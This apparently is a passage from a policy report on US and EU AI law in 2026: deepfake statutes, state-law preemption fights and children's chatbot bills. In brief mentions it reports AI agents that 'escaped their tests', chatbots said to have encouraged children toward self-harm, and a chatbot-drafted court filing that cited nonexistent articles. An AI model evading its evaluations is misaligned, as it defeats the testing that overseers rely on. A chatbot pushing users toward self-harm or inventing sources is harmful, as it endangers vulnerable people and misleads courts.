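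The elections went badly for the Republicans, and Common Dreams called the result a "Blue Tsunami", a partisan description of a strong Democratic year. The size of the victory has limited bearing on whether a law to slow AI can pass, because of the Senate's voting thresholds. Democrats entered the election with 47 of the 100 Senate seats, including two independents, and 22 Republican seats were on the ballot. They would have needed to win 13 of those to reach the 60 votes that end debate, and 20 to reach the two-thirds that overrides a veto. Winning 20 would have required victories in states like Wyoming and West Virginia, which Trump won by more than 40 points in 2024.

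A House majority can call executives to testify, demand documents about incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, and put conditions on agency spending. Hearings could put the companies' accounts on the public record, which Schumer's closed forums did not do. But any statute needs Trump's signature until January 2029, and he has rejected almost everything that Sanders and Casar want, so a pause could pass the House without becoming law.

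Measures that would make the accord's promises mandatory have better prospects. Trump has endorsed outside auditors, and Amodei and Altman have offered to admit evaluators, so a bill requiring both would write into law what the president and two of the largest companies have already accepted in public. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to move quickly on pending AI oversight bills, citing the agents that had escaped their tests. Those bills, which include the FRONTIER Act, are much narrower than a pause.

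## Laws against deepfakes and other synthetic media

The most important AI restriction that Congress has enacted is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025 after the House passed it 409 to 2. It covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including deepfakes, which are synthetic media that show a real person. It does not regulate frontier models or training compute. Broader bills on synthetic media have moved more slowly since then, and states that tried to restrict deepfakes of politicians have lost in court.

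### How the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed

Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2024, according to The 19th (2025). Representatives Maria Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, led it in the House. The Senate passed it unanimously that year. Congressional leaders added it to a year-end package and then removed it, so the sponsors had to reintroduce it. The Senate passed the new version by unanimous consent on 13 February 2025, according to Tech Policy Press.

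The sponsors argued for the bill mostly by telling victims' stories. Elliston Berry, a Texas student, was 14 when a boy at her school used AI to make fake nude pictures of her, and at 15 she joined First Lady Melania Trump at a White House event for the bill. The House debate also focused on victims. *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes* (2025), the Congressional Record's transcript, shows six speakers, three from each party, none of whom opposed the bill. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, described a teacher in his district who had made explicit pictures of his students from yearbook photos. Bilirakis said the police could not fully charge the man because the law covered real pictures but not AI-generated ones.

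Two Republicans, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Eric Burlison of Missouri, cast the only no votes in the House roll call. NewsNation's *Bill criminalizing deepfake revenge porn passes House, heads to Trump's desk* reports that 22 members did not vote. Massie thought the bill was "ripe for abuse", according to The Daily Signal.

Technology companies did not oppose the bill either. The Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk* lists Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok, X and Amazon among more than 120 organisations that supported it. In the debate, Salazar described the bill as a warning to Big Tech and named Snapchat, Instagram and TikTok, whose owners had all endorsed it.

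### The crime of publishing a "digital forgery"

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) defines a digital forgery as an intimate picture or video of an identifiable person, made or altered with AI or other software, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The law therefore does not cover an obvious cartoon. It is less clear whether a visible "AI-generated" label would also exempt a realistic picture.

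To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knowingly published it online and that:

- the person shown had not consented to publication
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting
- the picture is not a matter of public concern
- the defendant meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational

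If the person shown is under 18, prosecutors must instead show that the defendant meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse somebody sexually. The maximum prison sentence is two years for a forgery of an adult and three for one of a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if it shows a minor. During the debate, Salazar told offenders that they would be in jail "for a long time", which overstates these penalties.

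The same section covers real pictures, with nearly the same elements. Agreeing to pose for a picture, or sending it to a partner, does not count as consent to its publication.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish a forgery, but not to make one and keep it. It also puts no duty on the company whose software made the picture. A law firm that represents victims writes in The Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) that "nudify" apps, which undress the person in an ordinary photo, had been downloaded 483 million times and earned over $122 million by April 2026.

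### The 48-hour removal duty

The second half of the act took effect on 19 May 2026, after platforms had a year to prepare. It covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what users post, as well as sites that regularly publish intimate pictures without consent. Email and broadband providers are exempt, as are sites that choose their own content, such as a newspaper with a comment section.

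A victim, or someone acting for the victim, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the picture, states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent, and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to identify and remove known identical copies. A cropped or slightly altered copy may need a new request.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. The National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $53,088 per violation. Victims cannot sue a platform under the act.

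### The free-speech objections

Civil liberties groups aimed nearly all of their criticism at the removal duty. A coalition that included TechFreedom and the Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote to senators in February 2025 that the mechanism was "likely unconstitutional". In the passage quoted in Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*, the groups conceded that the criminal part has suitable exceptions for commercial pornography and matters of public concern, but objected that the removal system has neither. Publishing a news photograph that happens to show nudity would not be a crime, but a platform could still receive a request to remove it.

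EFF, a digital rights organisation, argued that the system threatens free expression, privacy and due process. The act gives people no right to contest the removal of a picture they posted, and EFF points out that it sets no penalty for abusive requests. American copyright law, which has a similar takedown system, lets users object to removals and recover damages from people who knowingly make false claims.

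The incentives favour removal. If a moderator thinks a request has a 5 per cent chance of being valid, leaving the picture up risks a fine of up to $53,088, for an expected cost of up to about $2,650. Removing a lawful picture costs the platform almost nothing, because the act protects it from claims over good-faith removals. This calculation somewhat overstates the pressure, since the FTC has to show that a platform failed to "reasonably comply", and one honest mistake may not meet that test. But a small site without lawyers would probably still take the picture down.

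President Trump gave the critics an example when he told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". A valid request has to concern an intimate picture, so the act doesn't let a politician remove ordinary criticism, but a platform with no time to check could grant a bogus request. Selective enforcement is another worry. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the FTC's chairman, whom Trump chose, wanted to enforce the act with the Department of Homeland Security.

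The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which represents victims of this abuse and campaigns for laws against it, was the most awkward critic for the sponsors. It supported making publication a crime but would not support the bill. Its president, Mary Anne Franks, explained the group's reservations on a Lawfare podcast after the House vote.

The sponsors replied that they had written the bill narrowly. It punishes only people who knowingly publish, and it covers a computer-generated picture only if a reasonable person would take it for a real one. That is a good defence of the criminal provision, which the coalition had already mostly accepted. It does little to answer the complaint about removals, because a platform can't establish within 48 hours what a court would take months to decide. It is still unknown whether platforms have removed much lawful material, since the removal duty is only about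 six months old.

### The first conviction and the FTC's warnings

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based AI models on his phone. Between December 2024 and June 2025 he harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude pictures, and sent fake videos of one of them to her co-workers. He also used the faces of local boys to make sexual abuse images, which he posted online.

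*First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in September. The sentence covers three crimes. Publishing forgeries carries at most two or three years, so most of the 15 must reflect the other two, cyberstalking and obscene images of children, which were already federal crimes. The act was in force for only the last few weeks of his campaign, but it filled a gap because Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes.

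Strahler was unusually easy to catch because he phoned and texted his victims himself, in one case 31 times in nine days. In *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), experts told Michigan Public that these prosecutions are becoming harder, and a stranger who posts anonymously from abroad would be far more difficult to find. In June 2026 the Justice Department also seized several websites that had published deepfake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026).

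The FTC has so far relied on warnings. Its chairman wrote to 15 large companies before the May deadline, including Alphabet, Apple, Discord, Meta, Reddit and X, and the agency opened a website for complaints, according to the FTC (2026). It then sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reports. In September it explained how to complain in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It does not appear to have brought a case against a platform, so no court has had to decide whether the removal duty is constitutional. The act has met four of the five measures of bipartisan support, but the fifth, survival in court, has not been tested.

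### The DEFIANCE Act: a right to sue

Victims can ask prosecutors or platforms to act, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not let them sue for damages. Since 2022 a separate federal law has let people sue whoever published real intimate pictures of them. The DEFIANCE Act would extend that right to sexually explicit forgeries. Successful plaintiffs could claim $150,000 without proving the amount of their losses, or $250,000 if the forgery was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

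The DEFIANCE Act also had sponsors from both parties. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, led the bill in the Senate. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, and Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, led it in the House. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, blocked Durbin's first request to pass it by unanimous consent in June 2024 because she thought it was too broad and might hold back American technology. The Senate passed an amended version a month later, but the House never took it up.

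In January 2026 the Senate passed the bill again by unanimous consent, just after users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had flooded X with sexualised pictures of real women and some children. The House appears not to have voted on it since, and the bill will expire with this Congress unless the House acts first.

Few groups openly oppose the DEFIANCE Act. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that had warned about the TAKE IT DOWN Act's effects on speech and privacy, asked Congress to pass it. In a lawsuit, a judge decides whether a picture is unlawful, so nobody has to make that decision in 48 hours.

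The DEFIANCE Act's main weakness is that it would rely on victims to sue. In arguing for their own bill, the sponsors of the TAKE IT DOWN Act noted that lawsuits are slow and expensive, can force victims to relive what happened, and require them to know who published the pictures. The DEFIANCE Act would help most in cases like Elliston Berry's, where the culprit was a classmate, though a teenager is unlikely to be able to pay $150,000 in damages.

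### The NO FAKES Act: rights over a voice and a face

The NO FAKES Act would cover much more than intimate pictures. It would give each person an intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness, and nobody could distribute a realistic digital replica without a licence. Platforms would have to remove unauthorised replicas. The bill would also ban products and services designed mainly to make them, which would cover a voice-cloning app built for impersonation but probably not a general model.

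Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, sponsors the bill with 15 co-sponsors, making eight supporters from each party. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved it on 18 June by voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted. Four members let the bill through but voiced concerns: Republicans Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt, and Democrat Alex Padilla. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it since.

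Cruz's doubts are notable because he wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers only intimate images. A synthetic video of a senator giving a speech he never gave falls outside that law, but it would be unlawful under the NO FAKES Act unless it fell within an exemption, such as those for parody, news and documentaries. The bill would therefore require platforms to make judgements about political speech that Cruz's law mostly does not require. Lee warned that protecting creators' rights could "inadvertently chill free speech".

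Coons's bill lets users contest a removal, which addresses one criticism of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. But NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, calls the procedure unworkable and expects platforms to delete lawful material to avoid penalties. Penalties could reach $750,000 for each unauthorised work, about 14 times the maximum fine under the TAKE IT DOWN Act for ignoring a request to remove an intimate picture. NetChoice also complains that the bill would not create the uniform national standard its sponsors promised.

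Public Knowledge objects that a licensable property right would mostly benefit media corporations and technology companies, which could acquire the rights to ordinary people's likenesses and exploit them. Coons modelled part of the bill on Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act, which also protects record labels that have contracts with musicians. The committee reduced liability where a replica only happens to resemble someone who isn't famous.

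Companies are divided on the bill. TikTok and Google's YouTube support it, perhaps because they prefer one federal rule to many state ones. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, collected more than 16,000 signatures for it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of its main supporters, wants to combine it with children's online safety rules and limited preemption of state AI laws in a larger package. That may help the bill reach the floor, but its passage would then depend on a much harder argument about state powers.

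### Election deepfakes

Legislators began regulating election deepfakes years before the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election with intent to harm a candidate or influence the result, and California passed a similar restriction. By the end of 2025 more than half the states had laws on synthetic media in campaigns, including Democratic states and Republican ones such as Florida and Alabama. Most of these laws require a label, and some ban deceptive material near an election.

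In January 2024, a political consultant used a synthetic copy of President Biden's voice in automated calls that urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. Federal regulators fined him $6 million under existing rules on disguised caller numbers, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the state charges.

In 2024 California went further than its 2019 law. That July Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody campaign advertisement with a synthetic voice of Kamala Harris, and Elon Musk shared it. Governor Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws on deceptive election material. AB 2839 let people sue over such material if it was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label it. Kohls sued at once, and X and the satirical site The Babylon Bee sued later.

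Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck down both laws in August 2025. His reasons differed for each:

- AB 2839 restricted speech because of its content, and political speech has the strongest protection under the First Amendment. The state therefore had to use the least restrictive means available. Mendez thought California could have relied on people answering false videos with more speech, and on existing laws such as those against defamation. The statute covered far more than defamatory falsehoods. It allowed parody only with a label, and the label's required size would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video.
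- AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law of 1996 that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Mendez did not need to reach the First Amendment to strike it down.

The ruling on Section 230 also helps explain why the TAKE IT DOWN Act is in a stronger position than state laws. Because states cannot override a federal protection that Congress can make exceptions to, they have much less room than Congress to require platforms to remove deepfakes, whatever the deepfakes show.

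In early 2026 a federal court in Hawaii ruled against the state's election deepfake law in another case brought by The Babylon Bee. In January 2025 a federal court refused to block Minnesota's law, but it did not find the law constitutional. It held that Kohls's videos were labelled parody that the law did not cover, and that the other plaintiff, a Republican legislator, had waited too long to sue. The state's expert on misinformation had used a chatbot to help draft his evidence, which cited articles that did not exist.

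Congress has not passed a law on deepfakes in elections. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, sponsored by Democrat Amy Klobuchar and co-sponsored by Republican Josh Hawley, would ban materially deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates. The Senate Rules Committee approved it by 9 votes to 2 in May 2024, but Republicans blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent that summer, and it never reached a roll-call vote on the Senate floor. The Federal Election Commission, which has equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats when all its seats are full, declined in September 2024 to write new rules on AI, saying that the existing ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates already applied.

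A law against political deepfakes requires someone to decide which claims are deceptive, and each party can imagine the other's officials doing it. The subject of a political deepfake is also a public figure with a campaign, reporters and an audience, and can reply within hours. Replying doesn't help a 14-year-old whose classmates have fake nude pictures of her. It is also less effective against a deepfake released the night before an election, which is why many states limited their laws to the final weeks of the campaign.

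### Bans on the tools, in Minnesota and the EU

The American laws described so far mostly punish publishers or impose duties on platforms. Minnesota targeted the software instead, banning "nudification" technology in 2026. Its House of Representatives was evenly split between the parties, so the bill needed votes from both to pass. xAI sued in July to block the law.

Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for nudify apps or for Musk, but thinks the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. He objects to how it is drafted. A general image model can make fake nudes as well as millions of harmless pictures, so a ban on software that can make fake nudes can cover much more than the apps people download to make them.

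The EU has also banned the tools. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the AI Act, did not include a ban. After the Grok episode, the Parliament and the member states' governments added one. The Parliament adopted its version in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The share in favour was slightly larger than for the original AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

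The ban covers AI systems that create sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system made to produce such material, or a general system without reasonable safeguards against producing it, and nobody may use a system to produce it. The reasonable-safeguards test addresses part of Masnick's objection, because a developer that has taken sensible precautions is not in breach just because a user gets round them. Fines for banned practices are the highest in the act, at up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

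The EU separately requires developers to mark the output of systems that generate images, audio, video or text, in a form that software can detect. For systems that were on the market before August 2026, this duty also started on 2 December. People who publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, but if the work is plainly satirical or artistic, they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil it. This is less intrusive than the label that filled Kohls's screen. Marks make it easier to identify content from honest creators, but someone making a fake nude will use software that doesn't add a mark, or will remove the mark.

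### Why the intimate-image laws were easy to agree on

| Measure | Who has a duty | Subject | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Publishers and platforms | Intimate images, real or fake | Law since May 2025; House vote 409–2 |
| DEFIANCE Act | People who make or share forgeries | Sexually explicit forgeries | Passed the Senate twice |
| NO FAKES Act | Publishers, platforms and makers of dedicated tools | Any realistic replica of a voice or face | Approved by a Senate committee |
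| State election laws | Mostly publishers | Deceptive media about candidates | Law in over half the states; struck down in California and Hawaii |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | Providers of the software | Fake intimate images | Law; xAI is suing |
| EU ban | AI developers and users | Fake intimate images and child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |

Legislators can meet the victims of intimate-image abuse. Three of the six House members who spoke about the TAKE IT DOWN Act described victims from their districts. An identifiable victim also matters legally. A federal appeals panel held in August 2026 that the First Amendment protects the private possession of AI-generated child abuse images if no real child appears in them, as Cole reports. The man in that case still faces charges for producing and distributing such images. Congress avoided much of this difficulty by limiting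 the TAKE IT DOWN Act to pictures of identifiable people. Election deepfakes, by contrast, harm voters in general, and it is very hard to show that a particular video changed anyone's vote.

Congress also had an established rule to extend to sexual deepfakes. Nearly every state already punished publishing real intimate pictures without consent, and 30 had laws that explicitly covered sexual deepfakes. By contrast, American law has never had a general ban on lying about politicians, and the federal right to one's own voice that Coons proposes would be new.

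Senator Ted Cruz's Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove only nonconsensual intimate images, and only on request. The largest platforms had already promised to remove such images. The NO FAKES Act would also cover voices, faces and political videos, with much larger penalties. The companies that had all supported Cruz's bill disagreed over this one.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act placed no burden on AI developers, who did not have to test a model, change its training or refuse a customer. This probably made the bill easier to pass, but the votes in Minnesota and the European Parliament suggest that legislators of different parties will accept some burden on developers when the harm is this clear. Developers then have a reason to resist, as xAI did in Minnesota by going to court after the legislators voted.

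## State AI laws, the Senate's 99–1 vote and children's chatbots

A company that dislikes a state's AI law can challenge it in court, as xAI did in Minnesota, or ask Congress to preempt it and similar laws in other states. In 2025 Congress came close to imposing a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1 after a compromise collapsed, partly over child protection.

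### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's main tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, by a single vote. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions. The package was a budget reconciliation bill, so Republicans did not need 60 votes in the Senate. But the Senate's Byrd Rule prohibits such bills from including provisions that have little to do with federal money.

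Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on grants. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that his committee's 5 June text attached the ten-year condition to $500 million of new money for BEAD, a federal programme that pays states to extend broadband. The Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's rules, accepted this version.

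Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed about how much money a state would risk. The whole programme is worth $42.45 billion, according to Neenan (2025). Split equally among the 56 states and territories, that is about $760 million each, while the new money alone is about $9 million each. A large state might give up $9 million to keep its AI laws, but few could afford to give up $760 million.

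According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and that others disliked putting popular broadband grants at risk.

### The compromise and the vote

Republicans held 53 Senate seats and could lose only three votes on the package, so Cruz negotiated with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of the Republican critics. They agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws, including some on children's safety online. Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) reports that a general law was exempt only if it dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

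That condition could have undone much of the exemption. If a state required chatbot companies to protect children, a company could argue in court that the burden was disproportionate, and the state might have to stop enforcing the law during the case. IAPP reports that Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids", a reference to the law that shields platforms.

Blackburn abandoned the deal within days. She said it could still let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives, and that Congress should pass national protections, such as the Kids Online Safety Act, before blocking state ones. She then joined Cantwell, Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Ed Markey in an amendment to delete the moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

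The Senate adopted the amendment early on 1 July 2025. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it. Cruz voted to delete his own proposal (Brodkin, 2025, *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*).

The vote is good evidence that senators of both parties would not publicly defend stopping states from regulating AI for years while Congress had no rules of its own, but weak evidence that 99 senators oppose preemption. The moratorium had already lost the support it needed, so a senator who liked the idea gained nothing by voting to keep it. Cantwell said that removing it would let Congress work on "a new federal framework", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Blackburn objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed its own. A year later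 she was reportedly leading Senate talks on a deal to limit state AI laws in return for child-safety bills and the NO FAKES Act, according to Biometric Update's *US child safety bill advances as lawmakers debate age assurance, AI rules*.

### The defence bill, the executive order and the 2026 proposals

In November 2025 House Republican leaders, backed by Trump, tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Democrats objected, as did some Republicans, including several governors, and the leaders left it out in early December.

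On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the BEAD broadband funds left over after networks are built. This was much the same financial pressure that the Senate had rejected five months earlier. The order also called for Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state rules but spare child-safety laws.

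An executive order can't cancel a state law. Only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress gave it, can preempt one, so the task force has to persuade judges that a state law already conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this argument against each of the administration's moves. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted wherever it conflicts with federal regulation.

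Colorado had already scaled back its AI law. Its 2024 act regulated AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. Both xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but Polis, a Democrat, had voiced reservations when he signed the original act, and legislators had already delayed it once. But Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in May 2026 despite a veto request from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon.

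In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted some state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan is now rewriting so that stricter state laws would survive.

Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A moratorium like the one proposed in 2025 therefore has very little chance in the next Congress. But 56 senators are too few to end debate or override a veto, so Democrats can't pass a national rule alone.

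### One national rule or fifty

Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, argues for a single standard. At a December 2026 panel covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he said states may define AI products differently. Some laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal data they would need to do it. He thinks such conflicts hurt small businesses most and may lead some to withdraw from a state.

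CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which is the trade group's own assumption. Without that revenue, the saving falls to $39 billion. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them.

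A better democratic argument for a national rule is that California's AI laws may affect people in Texas, who cannot vote for California's legislators.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, replied on the same panel that states had acted because Congress had not, and that they could test different approaches for Congress to copy. He would have states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Even a three-year ban worried him, and he said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His own Utah bill would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, which overlaps with the role he would give the federal government. He withdrew it in 2026 and plans to bring it back.

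Fiefia's division of labour is sensible, and it would address part of Schruers's complaint, since the largest developers would have one set of rules on catastrophic risk. States can also align their laws on their own, as New York did when it rewrote its RAISE Act to resemble California's SB 53. But Schruers finds the conflicts in age checks and chatbot rules, which would stay with the states.

Much of the disagreement is over whether a federal law should be a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which stops them. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, and judges could then resolve any direct conflicts. Companies gain less from a floor because they would still have to follow the strictest state's law as well as the federal one. Judges would also have to decide which of two different rules was more protective. The 2025 moratorium was harder to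 defend than an ordinary ceiling because it would have removed state rules without replacing them.

### The GUARD Act and companion chatbots

Blackburn's coalition with the Democrats was strongest on children's safety. Several parents say chatbots encouraged their children to harm themselves. Megan Garcia, whose teenage son Sewell killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, has become one of the best-known campaigners. Families like hers have attended committee meetings, much as victims of intimate deepfakes helped pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

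Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The bill would ban companies from offering anyone under 18 an "AI companion", meaning a chatbot designed to simulate friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapy. Companies would have to verify users' ages, for example with a government ID or information that a bank, app store or phone's operating system already holds. Chatbots could not pose as doctors, lawyers or therapists, and would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are not human. Companies whose products drew children into sexually explicit conversations or pushed them towards self-harm would face criminal fines of up to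 $250,000 per offence.

The committee had narrowed the bill before the vote. The earlier draft would have required age checks for AI systems generally, made it a crime merely to offer a chatbot that risked having sexual conversations with minors, and required chatbots to remind users every 30 minutes that they were not human.

Two of the senators who voted yes had doubts. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, worried about the security of the data collected in age checks. Cruz thought the bill still needed revision, and had introduced his own chatbot bill that week. The full Senate appears not to have voted on the GUARD Act since, so the 22–0 vote is strong evidence of support only within one committee.

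### What the other federal bills would require

Cruz's CHATBOT Act would give parents the decision that the GUARD Act would take away from them. The version introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), would let a child under 13 use a chatbot only through a family account controlled by a parent. A teenager would need a parent's verifiable consent, and companies would have to close existing accounts that lacked it. Parents could limit time, turn off notifications and block purchases. Companies would not have to ask for government ID to confirm consent. The bill covers services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot, so a chatbot inside a social media app might not be covered.

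The Commerce Committee approved an amended version on 5 August without opposition. The bill's supporters range from the America First Policy Institute to the American Federation of Teachers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The committee also approved three other bills by voice vote that day:

- The Youth AI Privacy Act, from Markey, would ban advertising to minors on chatbots. By default a chatbot could keep a minor's personal information for only 30 days, though a parent could extend this.
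- The Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act would order a study of AI toys and a joint plan from two federal agencies.
- The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), from Blackburn and Blumenthal, covers social media, games, messaging and video streaming. It has 75 co-sponsors, and an earlier version passed the Senate 91–3 in 2024.

The committee's Republicans and Democrats agreed about chatbots, but the same day they split 15–13 along party lines on a bill to require age checks on pornography sites. The bill needs another vote because too few senators attended in person.

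The committee did not take up the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855), which John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced in June. It would require more of developers than Cruz's bill, which Curtis and Schiff also sponsor. According to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before making a chatbot available to children, and could not design it to mimic human emotions in ways that isolate children or make them dependent. They would have to notify parents promptly if a child was in imminent danger. An independent auditor would check companies every year and publish a summary. California's legislators deleted an audit requirement from SB 53, so audits may be easier to pass into law for child safety than for catastrophic risk.

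The House passed its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June. Its chatbot rules are the lightest of the group. The act would bar chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals and require them to disclose that they are not people at the start of a session and whenever a minor asks. They would also have to give crisis hotline details and suggest a break after three hours (Bernard, 2026, *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*).

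| Bill | Could a 15-year-old use a companion chatbot? | Furthest stage found by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | No | Judiciary Committee, 22–0 |
| CHATBOT Act | Yes, with a parent's consent | Commerce Committee, voice vote |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Yes, if the company has assessed the risks and avoids fostering dependence | Referred to Commerce Committee |
| KIDS Act | Yes, with disclosures and reminders | Passed the House, 267–117 |

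### Why the House and Senate disagree

KOSA would impose a duty of care, requiring platforms to use reasonable care in their design to prevent or reduce listed harms, including eating disorders, depression and substance abuse. The KIDS Act contains a version of KOSA without that duty. It would instead require platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" for a shorter list of harms: serious threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, and financial scams.

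Under the Senate bill, officials could argue that a company had designed its platform carelessly if the algorithm kept showing extreme diet videos to a girl who then developed an eating disorder. The House bill does not list that harm, and for the harms it does list, a company could defend itself by showing that it had sensible policies. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, fears companies would also use the House bill to defend themselves in the lawsuits that families are already bringing.

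The duty of care also has serious critics, who argue that platforms would have to judge which lawful posts might make a teenager depressed, and that a cautious company would probably remove support groups along with harmful material. The Senate sponsors have narrowed the duty over the years to meet this objection. Even the House's weaker standard worries the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, which says the First Amendment does not let the government redesign the places where people speak.

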